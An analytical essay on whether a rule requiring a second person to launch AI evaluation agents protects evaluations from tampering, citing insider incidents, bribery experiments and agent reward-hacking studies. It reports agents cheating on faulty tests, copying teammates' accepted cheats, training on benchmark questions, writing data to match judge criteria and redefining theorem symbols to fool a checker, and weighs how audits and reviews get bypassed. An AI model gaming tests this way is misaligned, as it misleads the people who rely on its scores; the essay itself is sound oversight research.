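Nobody had told the agents to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, says some rules in the *PostTrainBench* prompt are so specific that they look like patches added after early trials. Cheating rates might well have been higher without those rules.

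Only the edit to the evaluation code needed control of the tests. The other three needed only the ability to choose the data and see the questions. The agents didn't run the final scoring either, and without the audit the contaminated models would have kept their scores. So if Ben launches eval-1 with questions that Ana or cur-1 has already seen, *d* is again close to zero. If he uses new questions, a model gains nothing from having memorized the old ones, and *d* may be large.

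The premise therefore holds for fewer problems than it first seems to. It covers edits to the scoring, and copied questions if the evaluator has fresh ones. It also covers an honest engineer's mistaken
 belief that arithmetic is the model's main weakness, if Ben doesn't share that belief. It doesn't cover backdoors, which are probably what people fear most from a malicious insider.

### What insiders have done

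The best-known case is from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to TechNode (2024), the company accuses a former doctoral intern of tampering with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because the intern was dissatisfied with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Early reports exaggerated the damage. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, the company denies losing more than $10 million and says its large language models were unaffected.

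A launch rule would have changed nothing here. The accusation concerns training code, and the intern would have needed permission to change that code, not to launch two kinds of agent. The damage was also disruption to the work, so there was no score for the rule to protect.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the company admitted that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised further checks and began publishing the prompts. xAI had also attributed an incident in February to an unauthorized prompt change (The Decoder, 2025).

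Separate launchers would have made no difference here either, because whoever did it changed a finished product and didn't start an agent. xAI already had a rule that involved a second person, but it had no software to stop people from skipping it.

Two later cases are even less like Ana's. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes an algorithm engineer in Beijing who was imprisoned for deleting models and training data to free server space for personal use. Backups and tighter delete permissions would have helped. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly taken model weights, source code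 or customer data. If the charge is true, this was spying, and no rule about launches would apply to it.

The rule would have prevented none of these four cases. A defender of the rule can reply that these are the cases we'd expect to hear about. A deleted dataset or a chatbot that rants about South Africa gets noticed within hours, but a person who skews the data and then the tests produces a model with good scores, which give nobody a reason to investigate. This is a fair point, but it only explains why evidence of such tampering might be missing, and doesn't show that the tampering happens.

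The reported motives are perhaps more informative than the methods. The intern was allegedly unhappy about resources, and the Beijing engineer wanted disk space. If people damage AI projects over matters like these, Ana could plausibly try to influence an evaluation because she has a deadline and has put three months of work into the dataset, perhaps without thinking of it as tampering.

### What launching controls, and what it doesn't

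Suppose the service refuses to let Ana launch eval-1, and Ben launches it instead. His agent still depends on a prompt template, a scoring guide for the judge, test tools and sets of questions, all made by other people. If Ana can edit any of these, she can influence an evaluation that she was barred from launching.

Small edits to a prompt can have large effects. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents working alone also received a sentence saying that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in a team setting that didn't get the sentence and had no earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated.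 The sentence was true and didn't recommend cheating. Someone could add one like it to a shared template without raising suspicion, or without meaning harm.

A shared library can also influence agents, even when no person launches an agent with bad instructions. Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems, and every successful submission went into a library that all the agents could read. One agent found a flaw in the checker, its trick went into the library, and other agents adopted it, some after initial reluctance. Other agents later objected, also without outside prompting. The trick was to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*).

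Training the model under test is another way to influence the judge's scores. In *PostTrainBench*, one agent read the scoring criteria of a health benchmark and wrote training data to match them. If Ben launched a judge with those criteria, it would score answers designed to meet them, even though Ana never touched the judge.

So launching isn't the only source of control, but it does give Ana some powers that editing a template doesn't. The launcher picks the checkpoint and the settings, decides when to stop, and can launch again. Suppose that T-7's score varies randomly from one evaluation to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then the best of ten honest evaluations will be about 3 points above the true average. Ana could inflate the reported score without altering any questions, by launching repeatedly and reporting only the best run.

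A company can narrow the gap by also counting the person who wrote a configuration as a source of the launch, as described earlier for indirect launches. This works for a file that Ana prepared for T-7, but for a template that the whole team has edited for two years, it would bar the whole team. For shared files, the company would do better to let people with no data work in the current runs approve changes, and to keep a fixed version for each evaluation.

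### Whether needing an accomplice deters

If Ana wants to rig the result of T-7 and can't launch the evaluation, she has to persuade Ben to help. Experiments suggest that this will stop her less often than common sense would lead us to expect.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants in Munich play a bribery game for ten rounds. The "four-eyes principle" means requiring two people. The briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenters tripled. An official who accepted the money could then do the briber a favor worth 16 units, which cost the official 4 units and the public 24.

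One official decided alone in some groups, and two decided together in others. If the two disagreed twice, they could chat for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a dishonest one.

With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official had the same incentives as a single official, and 42% when the two had to share the bribe and the cost. If two officials had each agreed independently a quarter of the time, only about 6% would have succeeded. Schikora concludes from the choices and the chat messages that pairs were better at working out that keeping the briber's trust was profitable, and that arguments about profit displaced concern for others.

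Schikora's game differs from Ana's situation in important ways. The instructions used neutral language and didn't mention bribery. Nobody could get caught, and a cost of 4 units represented that risk instead. The two officials also received the offer together, whereas Ana would have to raise the subject with a colleague who might report her. On the other hand, if Ana and Ben share a manager and a deadline, they both gain from a high score for T-7, and they may persuade each other to read the results generously without either of them proposing anything improper.

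In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side instead. Adding that person made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Engineers at a company work together for months, so the repeated game is the closer match. However, Schikora's game was also repeated, and there the second person made things worse. The results may differ because of which side the second person was on or because of other details of the games, and two laboratory studies can't settle which.

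Figures from real fraud cases are just as hard to interpret. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Frauds with three or more perpetrators had a median loss almost six times that of frauds by one person. A skeptic of the rule can say that people do find accomplices and that separation of duty fails in the most expensive cases. A supporter can say that people acting alone steal less because the controls work on them, and both may be right. ACFE also reports that organizations with anti-fraud controls had lower losses and found frauds sooner, but those organizations may differ in other ways, and the cases include only frauds that were discovered.

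Needing an accomplice probably deters Ana from a plan that both people would recognize as fraud, because she takes a risk as soon as she mentions it. It does much less against optimism that they share, so the NIST proposal's advice to use separate people with divergent interests is worth following here. Ben is a better choice if his bonus doesn't depend on T-7.

### Two launchers and one model

Suppose Ben is completely independent of Ana, but eval-1 runs on the same model as cur-1. Then eval-1's check on cur-1's work is not fully independent, even though two people are involved.

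Vaid's study is the most direct evidence on how agents influence each other. It includes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on one OpenAI model. When agents worked alone on a problem with a faulty test, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected.

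Vaid didn't vary who launched the agents, so the results can't show whether two launchers are better than one. They suggest that a shared record matters a great deal. If eval-1 can read cur-1's notes and they contain a trick that once passed a check, eval-1 may pick up the trick no matter who launched eval-1.

The carry-over to new work was weaker, which is encouraging for the launch rule. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem. An evaluation agent that starts fresh, with a different task and no access to the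 curation agent's records, should be much less likely to pick up cheating than a teammate in the same workspace. The company can arrange this whether or not Ana launches both agents.

Using the same model on both sides may also be less of a problem than it sounds, at least for crude cheating. In one experiment, Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions. It ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The model could evidently recognize in someone else's code what it was willing to do itself. (When other agents then saw those cheats in the record, nearly all labeled as rejected, 59 of 172 still cheated.)

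But a gap in a dataset is harder to spot than code that returns the expected answer to one particular test. For example, if the model behind cur-1 tends to overlook questions in minority languages, eval-1, which runs on the same model, may not test for them, and two honest launchers won't notice the gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the related concern that bad behavior can spread through a group of agents, but adds that the strength of the effect is not yet clear.

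Models also differ a lot. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had an accepted cheat in view. In *PostTrainBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had no contamination flags. A company could therefore require that curation and evaluation run on models from different developers. This might do more for independence than a second launcher would, but it would not ensure that there is one, since Ana could launch two agents on different models and still choose both the data and the questions.

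### Other ways to involve a second person

The launch rule competes with at least three other controls, and each one catches something different.

| Control | What it is good at catching | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Run-scoped launch rule | One person's blind spots; repeated launches until the score looks good | Backdoors; influence through shared prompts and known questions |
| Evaluation by a separate team or outside body | The same, plus pressure from a shared deadline | Backdoors; whatever the company doesn't give the evaluators |
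| Review of launch configurations by a second person | Odd instructions and a narrow choice of tests, before any work starts | What the agent does after the launch; a reviewer who approves without reading |
| Audit after the fact | Copied questions and altered scoring code, whoever launched the agents | Harm done before the audit; disguises that the auditor misses |

A separate evaluation team gives the company nearly everything the launch rule does, and its members' work isn't judged by T-7's scores. An outside body is more independent still, but it takes longer and doesn't know which weaknesses the engineers suspect. If the company already has a separate evaluation team, the launch rule mostly enforces the existing arrangement and guards against someone on the data side running the tests as a one-time exception.

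Review of configurations is the least restrictive of the four. Ana may launch both agents, but Ben first reads what she has asked them to do. He doesn't need to be able to run an evaluation, so the company can draw on more people. But a configuration contains instructions, and the problems in *PostTrainBench* arose from what agents did under instructions that forbade cheating, which Ben would have approved. The xAI case also shows that a review works only if the software makes it unavoidable.

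An audit looks at what the agents did. *PostTrainBench* relied on one, and it caught a disguised copy of the test questions. Rank and colleagues admit that their auditing model may have missed some cases and flagged others wrongly. An audit can also come too late. In Vaid's experiments, copying of an accepted cheat fell only from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. If an audit finds test questions in T-7's data after the release, customers already have the model. Auditing the data before training, as Kang and colleagues did, avoids this, but it can only catch problems that somebody has thought to check for.

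A company that could adopt only one of these controls should probably choose the audit, together with test questions that the data side has never seen. This addresses the best-documented problem, contamination by agents whose launchers meant no harm. But someone has to configure the audit and read the findings, and if that person is Ana, the company still has the original problem. The audit therefore needs its own separation of duty, and a rule about launchers is one way to provide it.

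### A formality, or cheap and worth having

The best case that the rule is a formality is that it changes nothing about the evaluation except the name in the launch record. Ben opens the launch form, selects T-7 and the company's standard test suite, and presses the button. Ana helped to write the suite and knows the questions. The prompt comes from a template they both edit, and Ben's agent runs on the same model as Ana's. The rule also wouldn't have stopped any of the four insider cases, and it can't detect a backdoor. It might even do harm if managers see "independent evaluation" in a report and cancel the audit.

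The best case for the rule is that it gives some protection for little extra work or money. The company needs launch records anyway to investigate incidents, and the check is a lookup in those records. Staffing also costs little if enough qualified engineers work on overlapping runs. Under the rule, Ana can't launch ten evaluations and keep the best, and Ben has to be willing to put his name to the result. He will sometimes ask why a test is missing. If they collude, a second person might confess, or will at least have left a false statement in a form.

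A rough calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Let *q* be the chance that a run has a serious problem, *L* the loss if nobody finds it before release, and *c* the cost of the rule for each run. The rule pays for itself if

*q* · *d* · *L* > *c*

Suppose the rule costs $1,000 of Ben's time, a missed problem costs $1 million, and *d* is 0.2. The rule is then worth having if more than one run in 200 has such a problem. These numbers are invented, but with stakes that large, the rule's cost hardly matters and its value depends almost entirely on *d*. In the scene with the launch form, *d* is practically zero, so the rule would prevent almost nothing even if it were free. If Ben picks the tests himself, has questions Ana hasn't seen and doesn't share her deadline, *d* could easily be large enough.

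The supporters are therefore right if the rule also makes the second launcher responsible for choosing the tests, but the skeptics are right if it controls only who presses the button. Choosing the tests would take Ben perhaps a few days instead of a few minutes, which is still little time compared with a loss of $1 million.

No published experiment appears to measure *d* for human launchers, but a company could do so fairly easily. Anthropic has used a suitable design for a different question. It trained three models to sabotage the company's work and had a human auditor examine them alongside two harmless models, without knowing which were which. To test the launch rule, a company could plant flaws in the data of a few dozen small training runs without telling the engineers. The person who launched the data-curation agent would evaluate half of the runs, and a colleague would evaluate the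 rest. If the colleagues find no more of the flaws than the launchers do, the company can drop the rule and free up Ben's time.
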